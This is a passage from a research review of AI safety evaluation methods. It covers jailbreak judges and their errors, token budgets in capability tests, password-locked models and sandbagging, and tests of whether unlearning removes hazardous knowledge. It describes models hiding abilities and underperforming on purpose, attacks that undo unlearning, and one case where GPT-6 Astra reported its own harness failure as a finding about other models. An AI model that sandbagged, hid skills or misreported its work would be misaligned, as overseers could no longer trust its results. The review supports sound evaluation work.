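A larger comparison gives better evidence that different judges can rank models similarly. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) scored 79 models with both a keyword rule and GPT-4o-mini. The keyword rule gave higher attack success rates, but the two rankings had a Spearman's correlation of 0.87. At that correlation, if both sets of scores roughly follow bell curves, the two judges would order about one pair of models in six differently. This comparison also had no human labels, so the agreement doesn't show that either ranking is correct.

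Helm and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing a defence, in this case an example of a refusal placed before the user's prompt. The first method used the example that had worked best on the model with the most similar behaviour, and the second used the one that had worked best on a model from the same developer. With the keyword rule as the judge, the first method cut attack success by 32.7 points and the second by 28.6. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the cuts were 22.1 and 21.2 points. The first method still ranks higher, but its advantage shrinks from 4.1 points to 0.9, which might not justify the extra work.

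Scoring the same saved answers with several judges isolates the judge's effect. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) did this with four judges to test whether adding a decoy image makes a defence more effective. On the attack where the judges disagreed most, the attack success rates they gave differed by a factor of two to four, but the decoy helped under all four. The judges disagreed about answers that contained the working structure of an attack program without its harmful part.

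The effect was large, so the judges could more easily agree on its direction. For one model, a judge put the attack's success rate at 31% without the decoy and 3% with it. Judges that disagree this much about success rates might well disagree about which of two similar defences is better.

### Judges that do no better than a coin flip

Automated judges need to be compared with people even when they agree with each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on answers from four open models under five attacks. Of the 6,642 answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, people labelled only 1,437 as harmful.

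The main accuracy test used 2,746 of these answers, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges often did little better, and their accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic of the request. On requests with no jailbreak, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. JailJudge was slightly worse than chance on Llama's answers to one attack and moderately better than chance on its answers to another.

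Combining the judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all the judges gave the same verdict, and it contradicted the human labels.

Judge errors can change which attack looks strongest. Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a prompt's characters and tries up to 10,000 versions, had the highest measured success rate in one paper's comparison. It fell to last place when the paper multiplied each attack's score by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

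This correction may understate Best-of-N's success rate. Precision applies to a single answer, but a request counts as a success if any answer to it is harmful. If precision is 20% and the judge flags five answers to a request, the chance that at least one is harmful is 67%, assuming the errors are independent. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

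False positives also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 harmless answers to each. In their test of Llama 2 with 100 plain attempts per request, keyword matching counted every request as a success, twice as many as the rubric did. Judge error therefore differs between candidates tested with different numbers of attempts.

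*A Coin Flip for Safety* shows the ranking reversing only for attacks. Judge accuracy also varied between models, which could reverse the ranking of models too. The paper tested no defences, but it suggests that defences such as Circuit Breakers may make judging even harder.

### Why another study found accurate judges

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two collections of answers and found much higher accuracy. On the first collection, the HarmBench judge matched the human labels 88.3% of the time and the StrongREJECT rubric 89.5%. The rubric reached 93.0% on the second. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer covers each one, was the most accurate judge on both collections, with 92.3% and 95.2%.

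The choice of answers probably explains much of the difference. Mu's first collection includes refusals, which are easy to recognise, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only answers that one judge had already flagged as successful attacks. Mu's second collection leaves out refusals, but 257 of its 330 answers were failed attacks, so a judge that flagged nothing would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time on that collection, although more than a third of the answers it flagged were failed attacks.

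A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates from a published test apply to a new set of safeguards. Mu's results give some reason to trust the rubric ranking of the eight attacks more than the keyword ranking. But Mu used a different model to apply the rubric, so the results don't establish how accurate Nguyen and colleagues' version is.

Studies also define success differently. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people counted instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions would not work. The StrongREJECT rubric gives such an answer a low score if it is vague or unconvincing. Two judges can therefore rank attacks differently even when each is correct by its own standard.

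### Close scores and distant scores

People find close cases hard to order even when they agree on a definition. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rate the risk of images, requests and answers from 0 to 100. Five people then compared 600 pairs of items, marking one item as riskier or the two as equal.

| Difference in the model's scores | People agreed on the riskier item | People called it a tie | People chose the other item |
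|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

People agreed with the model's order only slightly more often than they reversed it when the scores were less than 5 points apart, but they almost always agreed when the scores were at least 50 points apart.

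Wang and colleagues compared single items, not whole systems, so the table doesn't give the chance that one safeguard's 5-point lead over another is real. A safeguard's score averages many answers, so random errors on individual answers partly cancel out. Errors that consistently favour one safeguard do not.

### Correcting each system's score by hand

If people label a sample of a system's answers, a tester can estimate the judge's error rates and reverse their effect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which comes from solving the judge-error formula for α:

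estimated true rate = (measured ASR − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

For system X, this is (60% − 30%)/(90% − 30%), or 50%. For system Y, it is (46% − 16%)/(76% − 16%), also 50%. Using separate error rates for each system removes the false difference.

To save work, a tester might label one mixed sample and use its error rates for both systems. If half the sample comes from X and half from Y, the estimated TPR is 83% and the FPR is 23%. The corrected scores are about 62% for X and 38% for Y. The correction widens the false difference from 14 points to 23 because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any remaining error.

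Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a test of two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (TPR − FPR of 0.09) than Qwen's (0.38). In the table, a positive number means that Gemma did better.

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
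|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate samples | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer worse, and its confidence interval did not reflect the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ ranked the interventions correctly, though it overstated the difference between them threefold.

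PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample)

The method chooses λ to reduce random error. Suppose people label a sample of a safeguard's answers and find harm in 12% of them, while the judge flags 30% of that sample and 34% of all the answers. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 12% + 0.5 × (34% − 30%) = 14%. When the judge is poor, λ approaches zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels and avoids dividing by a number close to zero.

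Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, along with the difference between models, and making a weaker claim if the judge is poor or treats the models differently. A close comparison can still be wrong when these checks look good. On maths exam questions, where the models were only 0.3 points apart, the checks looked fairly good, but the shared correction still produced a confident estimate of a 5.7 or 8.9 point difference, depending on the judge. Those questions had known answers, and harmful answers may be harder to label.

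The sample must also include answers the judge did not flag, since otherwise a tester can't estimate how many harmful answers the judge misses. Estimating this takes many labels when attacks rarely succeed. If 5% of a safeguard's answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains about ten harmful ones. If the judge catches eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR runs from about 44% to 97%.

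## Capability tests with little elicitation

Tests of dangerous skills often have an answer key, so the judge's errors matter less than in jailbreak tests. A bigger problem is the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score when testers make little effort and its score when they try their hardest. A developer who uses a quick test to decide which of several models needs the strictest safeguards relies on this gap being similar across the models.

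*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it answers well when testers ask in a particular way, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would bring out good answers. In a translation test, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because the prompt would then supply the skill. Small details can also matter, and the paper cites a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

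### Longer runs

Many capability tests now let a model run commands on a computer one at a time, choosing each based on the results so far. To control costs, testers limit the number of tokens the model can use. A model that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was about to succeed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised these limits for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their software summarised earlier steps when a run grew too long for the model to process at once, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average gain over the largest budget that published tests typically use.

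| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
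| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

For a ranking, the spread in gains across models matters more than the average gain. On HealthBench, every model gained so little that a two-point lead under the usual limit would almost certainly hold. On FrontierMath, the spread was nearly as large as the average, so some models gained far more than others, and even a ten-point lead might not hold. Chance may explain part of this spread, because the test used only twelve FrontierMath problems, each worth about 8 points.

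The gain also depends on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were correct and 8.3 points when they didn't. This feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack works, but less so for someone with a hard biology question and no way to check the answer.

A token limit affects the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares 78 of the institute's own hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In both sets, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take.

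One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so below that limit a test that counts only completed attacks gives every model zero. Counting completed steps still separates them. In AISI's comparison of seven models, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8.

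### Newer models gain more from longer runs

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on its own private hacking tasks, with much larger token budgets than usual. All the models improved, but the newer ones improved more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

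AISI also measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it has an 80% chance of completing. For one recent model, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder reports that time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

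These gaps vary widely, but they mostly don't change how the generations rank, because the models with larger gaps already score higher. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tended to start solving tasks at lower budgets and to improve faster as the budget grew, although the faster improvement did not appear on HealthBench. The newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. In AISI's comparison of seven models, each generation beat its predecessor at the same budget. A low-budget test can therefore rank the generations correctly while understating the differences between them.

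Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A quick test with only a few tasks could include enough of these to rank two generations in the wrong order.

Rival models of the same age may not follow this pattern at all. On AISI's hacking tasks, success rates rise by about the same number of points each time the budget doubles. Suppose model J succeeds 30% of the time with 2 million tokens and gains 3 points per doubling, while model K starts at 25% and gains 5. The number of doublings before K catches up is:

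J's lead/(K's gain per doubling − J's gain per doubling) = 5/(5 − 3) = 2.5

K therefore overtakes J at about 11 million tokens. At 50 million, K succeeds about 48% of the time and J about 44%. A test that stopped at 2 million tokens would rank them wrongly for an attacker who can afford more than 11 million. Many attackers can, because an average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10.

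These results come mostly from hacking tasks, where a model can check its own work. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks.

### Several short runs instead of one long one

A tester can also use extra tokens for more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budgets, using ten runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath.

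The newer models gained less from short runs. On TerminalBench, the older model gained more in 13 of the 15 possible pairs among six models. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

Older models usually start with lower scores, so larger gains for them can reverse a ranking. But newer models may gain less partly because they solve more tasks on the first try and have less room to improve. In that case, extra attempts narrow the gap between scores without necessarily changing their order. A comparison of only six models is a weak basis for predicting which will happen, but it does show that extra effort can favour newer or older models, depending on how the tester uses it.

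### Agent software and scoring rules

Agent software runs a model's commands, stores its history and determines when the run ends. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple software for every model, which made the comparison fair but may have held some models back more than others.

Models can also use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organise scattered information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below GPT-6.1 Sol on one family of tasks with about a fifth of the tokens, and 27.1 points below it on another with about a quarter. These ratios are approximate because the agent programs count tokens differently. Still, the same token limit could stop Sol partway through a task without ever affecting Sonnet, which could reverse their ranking.

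Extra effort does not always raise scores. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.6 Terra used 12% more tokens at a higher reasoning setting, and its average score changed by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7).

Even with an answer key, the program that marks the answers can affect how models rank. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench. Both ask models to rate the severity of software flaws and to identify who carried out an attack. The two benchmarks ranked the same ten models quite differently, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for rating flaws and 0.24 for identifying attackers. Ignoring ties, more than a third of the pairs of models changed order.

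The two benchmarks have different rules for finding the answer in a model's text and for accepting alternative names, such as a hacking group's aliases. The paper did not isolate the effect of these rules, so differences in the questions may also matter. A single factor explained 95% of the variation in scores across all the tasks it examined, so scores can largely move together and still produce different rankings.

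### Giving every model the same practice

A student who has practised last year's exams may beat an equally able student who hasn't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, describe the same problem in language models. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles common tests. The material doesn't contain the tests' own questions, so this isn't cheating, but it prepares some models better than others.

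Suppose one model scores 60% on a chemistry test and another scores 50%. After both train on the same practice questions, they score 65% and 75%. The first model gains 5 points and the second gains 25, so their order reverses. The original scores reflected preparation as well as ability.

In *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) checked how much unequal preparation matters in practice. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters, from six families including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and 24 benchmarks on subjects such as language, science, maths and medicine. They tested each model on each benchmark before and after fine-tuning it on that benchmark's training questions. Every model trained for five passes on the same questions, up to 50,000 per benchmark. They tried three learning rates for each model and kept the version that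 did best on a separate set of questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

They then measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed about the order of the models.

| Benchmarks compared | Kendall's tau without fine-tuning | Kendall's tau with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs, on average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions Open with each of the others, on average | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| The two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

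Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average ranked 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards, so equal practice removed about half of these disagreements.

Fine-tuning seems to have mostly brought out differences that already existed between the models, rather than creating the agreement in rankings by teaching them all the same things. Zhang and colleagues ranked the models before any fine-tuning by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, using text from 2025 that the models could not have seen in training. For base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning.

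Perplexity is another low-effort test that predicts how models rank on a high-effort one, but for instruction-trained models the average tau was only 0.51. Instruction training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text and better at answering questions, so perplexity no longer ranks them well. Most models in use have had this training, so developers can't rely on perplexity to compare them.

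The rise from 0.52 to 0.76 measures agreement between benchmarks, not between a model's scores before and after fine-tuning. It shows that unequal preparation changes rankings, but not how often a single benchmark picks the wrong model when the models haven't been fine-tuned. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the results may differ for longer dangerous tasks.

The ranking a developer needs depends on what attackers can do. If anyone can download a model's weights, an attacker can fine-tune it, so the ranking after equal fine-tuning is the relevant one. If people can reach the model only through a chat window, the ranking without fine-tuning better reflects the actual risk. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between a model's performance and its potential, and recommend measuring both.

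Equal practice isn't always possible, since many benchmarks have no training questions and some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) works around the lack of training questions by preparing the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and a reward signal makes some of its answers more likely. It finds similar agreement between rankings.

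Developers could also prepare for a leaderboard that fine-tunes every entry. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses this as a game between developers. Under ordinary testing, the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always do better by changing its strategy. The paper proves that when every model is tuned equally before the test, under mild conditions the game has exactly one stable outcome, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

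### Models that hide an ability

All these comparisons assume that a model tries to do well. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous skill from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. A capable model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would distort a ranking, because the test would greatly understate one candidate's skill but not the others'.

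Greenblatt and colleagues built models with hidden abilities so that they would know exactly which abilities were hidden. For the coding version, they trained Deepseek-7B-Coder to write good programs when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, when it didn't. An auditor who didn't know the password would rank this password-locked model about equal to Pythia-1B. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the hidden ability returned.

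| What the tester has | How much ability returned |
|---|---|
| Good examples of long answers, such as programs or maths solutions | Often most of it, after a single example |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | Most of it, after a few hundred examples |
| Good explanations of bugs in programs | Much of it, but never the full level |
| Answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B | More than Llama 7B's own level, but less than the full level |
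| Poor examples and a way to recognise good answers | Most of it through reinforcement learning, if the examples weren't too poor |

A single example can't teach a model to program, so fine-tuning must have brought out a skill the model already had. Fine-tuning also restored skills that the examples didn't cover, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with different passwords. An auditor may therefore not need to guess which skill is hidden.

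The uneven recovery is a problem for ranking models, because a locked model may rank below an honest one after fine-tuning even if the two are equally good at explaining bugs. The examples probably caused the shortfall, since training on answers from the unlocked model, which an auditor normally doesn't have, restored the ability almost completely.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skills exceed those of the people who write the training examples. They also tested fairly simple locks on models that are small by current standards. A model that underperformed in pursuit of its own goals might be harder to unlock. Fine-tuning also doesn't measure what a model could do with new tools or better agent software, so even a fully unlocked model can have an elicitation gap.

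### Benchmark rankings and real work

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A combined score can hide differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra scored 164.

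Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. These tasks require a model to gather context and use tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet. This result is consistent with their near-tie on the index.

Later versions of the two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the top two places on the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on Epoch's work tasks, and none of the six met the employee standard.

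Ranking at the top of a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model can do a particular job well enough. The work tasks all come from one organisation, so these results may not carry over to other work, including the planning that a serious misuse attempt would need.

The requirements also vary in difficulty, so two models with the same percentage may have different strengths. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

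## Tests of whether a dangerous capability was removed

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in their password-locked models. A developer who tries to remove a dangerous ability can hide it by accident. A model that has lost some knowledge and a model that has only stopped showing it can give the same wrong answers, and so get the same score on a test that asks questions, even if an attacker could restore the ability far more easily in the second.

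Here, developers use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge rather than one person's records. They collect texts on the hazardous subject and some ordinary texts, then train the model further to do badly on the hazardous texts and as well as before on the ordinary ones. One widely used method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) when the text is hazardous.

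### A multiple-choice test with a floor at 25%

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the usual test for such methods, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its questions cover knowledge related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four answer choices, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%.

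Developers aim for 25% accuracy on WMDP, which is chance level and the floor of the scale, so successful methods score about the same. *SAUL* (2026) tuned all the methods it compared to score close to chance, and their average WMDP accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point. Researchers still use direct WMDP accuracy to rank methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a new method with RMU.

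Scores well above the floor can mislead too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. A model that scores 40% may therefore be guessing from patterns in the answer choices, without knowing any hazardous biology. They removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions.

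### Knowledge that is gone and knowledge that is only hidden

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that hides a model's knowledge by redirecting its activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions falls from 43.1% to 26.5%, while general knowledge barely declines. The score is close to chance even though all the knowledge is still in the weights.

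Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even perfect behaviour does not prove that a capability was removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only to represent ideal unlearning of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The difference must therefore come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. They found the same result in an arithmetic experiment where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

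A simple formula shows what this does to a ranking. Suppose a model scored 70% before unlearning and 25% afterwards, and fine-tuning wins back half of the remaining loss every *h* steps:

accuracy = 25% + 45% × (1 − 2^(−steps/*h*))

Let *h* be 10 for a model that only hides the knowledge and 1,000 for a model that has lost it.

| Fine-tuning steps | Knowledge hidden | Knowledge gone |
|---|---|---|
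| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 50 | 69% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 70% | 70% |

The two models look the same with no fine-tuning and after a lot of it, because enough training can teach either one the subject. Only tests with a moderate amount of fine-tuning can tell them apart. A tester can also count the fine-tuning steps a model needs to return to a fixed score.

### Early evidence from real methods

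*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines whether unlearning really differs from ordinary refusal training. It compares two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, a standard way to train a model to refuse. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
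|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answers read from the model's inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Text added to the prompt after an automated search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Brief fine-tuning | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The direct scores are within 2 points of each other, so they don't reliably rank the methods. The prompt attack and fine-tuning both rank NPO as safest and RMU as least safe, as do two other attacks. Reading the inner layers instead ranks RMU as safest, so a developer who relied on that test would have concluded that RMU had erased the knowledge most thoroughly.

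Fine-tuning on a few texts that did not contain the tested knowledge restored almost as much accuracy, or slightly more in NPO's case, so the knowledge must have survived. NPO and DPO had lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 6 and 8 points, compared with 1 point for RMU. Some of their apparent resistance may therefore come from damage to the model as a whole.

### Eight methods under three kinds of test

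Che and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 65 models. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget hazardous biology, saved eight versions from each training run, and added one published model. They tested the models with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model itself by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or disturbing its activations. Fine-tuning was especially effective, and no fine-tuning run lasted more than 50 steps.

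The table shows the best version from each method, with its accuracy on the biology questions under direct questioning and under the most successful attack of each kind.

| Method | What it does with hazardous text | Direct | Prompt attack | Tampering | Gap (tampering − direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 1 |
| ELM | Imitates a model that doesn't know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% | 47 |
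| GradDiff | Trains the model to predict it badly | 25% | 27% | 67% | 42 |
| RMU | Scrambles the activations | 26% | 34% | 57% | 31 |
| RR (circuit breaking) | Redirects the activations to unrelated ones | 26% | 28% | 66% | 40 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 8 |
| RepNoise | Makes the activations resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 36 |
| PB&J | Cuts out the parts of the activations it depends on most | 31% | 32% | 64% | 33 |
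| RMU + LAT | Adds training against disturbed activations to RMU | 32% | 39% | 64% | 32 |

Direct questions and tampering rank 20 of 26 pairs of methods in opposite orders, excluding ties, which gives an inversion rate of 77% and a Kendall's tau of about −0.54. ELM ranks first on direct questions but last under tampering, because it leads RMU by only 2 points on direct questions and the gap between its two results is 16 points larger than RMU's.

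Despite the tau of −0.54, it is safer to assume that direct questions give almost no information about the order under tampering than to reverse the direct ranking. One would expect this from scores so close to the floor. Many of the differences are tiny, and only seven pairs are at least 4 points apart on both tests. Four of those pairs, all involving ELM, reverse order between the tests, and three keep the same order.

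TAR seems to be the exception, with a gap of only 8 points. But the TAR and GradDiff models had become barely fluent, scoring 0.12 and 0.13 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found similar damage in another TAR model. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on the MMLU-Pro exam, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because it no longer followed the answer format. A model can therefore resist relearning because it has lost general ability. Without TAR and GradDiff, 10 of the 13 untied pairs still reverse.

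Che and colleagues also combined safety and usefulness in a single unlearning score:

(fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability)/(original WMDP accuracy − 25%)

ELM's WMDP accuracy fell by 46 points and its general ability by about 3, which gives a score of (46 − 3)/45, or 0.95. RR scored highest at 0.96, and RMU scored 0.84. A developer who planned to publish the weights and chose by this score would release RR instead of RMU. Both do badly after tampering, but RR does worse, reaching 66% compared with RMU's 57%.

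### Using fine-tuning to anticipate unseen prompts

Tampering may also be informative about prompt-only attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. To check this, Che and colleagues treated their five prompt attacks as unknown. They compared the best prompt attack on each model with the more successful of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. The fine-tuning restored at least as much accuracy as the prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as a secret attack supplied by AISI on 60 of 65.

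Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, though the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper bound. The estimate can also be far too high, as with RR, where the best prompt attack reached 28% and tampering reached 66%.

Milder changes better predicted vulnerability to prompts. Models that regained more accuracy when the team fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, or deleted some of their weights, tended to be more vulnerable. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the result of the worst prompt attack modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models descend from one original, and many are successive versions from the same training run, so they provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

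The predictions generalized poorly to other questions. On AISI's own biology test, most tampering results added little predictive power beyond the WMDP score.

### Models that never learned the material

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by removing hazardous texts before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total. They also applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model and compared it with the others.

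| Test of hazardous biology knowledge | Which method did better |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, asked directly | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| The same subject, with each answer scored separately | Filtering, slightly |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps | Filtering |
| Questions with the answer in an accompanying passage | Circuit breaking |
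| Fine-tuning and an accompanying passage | Neither held up |

The stricter filter lowered accuracy from 43% to 35% on the multiple-choice questions, and from 36% to 24%, about chance, when the model had to judge each answer separately. A developer who used only the multiple-choice test would have picked circuit breaking, which failed quickly even when the model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking would be the right choice if attackers mostly supply the missing facts themselves, for instance through a search tool, because a filtered model can still use facts it is given.

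Two studies of smaller models found the same contrast between filtering and RMU. One of them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. RMU models started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so RMU looked safest. But in the largest models (1.8 billion parameters), the filtered versions needed between 1.5 and 13 times as much medical text as RMU to catch up with an unfiltered model. Among the filters, removing individual medical words and phrases best resisted this relearning, and removing whole documents resisted it least. RMU's disadvantage also grew with model size, so a test on small models would understate it.

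### Whether the order depends on the amount of fine-tuning

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tried several ways to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then counted the fine-tuning steps each version needed to match an unfiltered model on biology. The model treated with RMU needed 50 steps, the one trained with a weak data filter needed 325, and the one trained with a strict filter needed 350. The paper's own method, SGTM, confines the unwanted knowledge to a small set of weights during training and then deletes those weights. The SGTM model also needed 350 steps.

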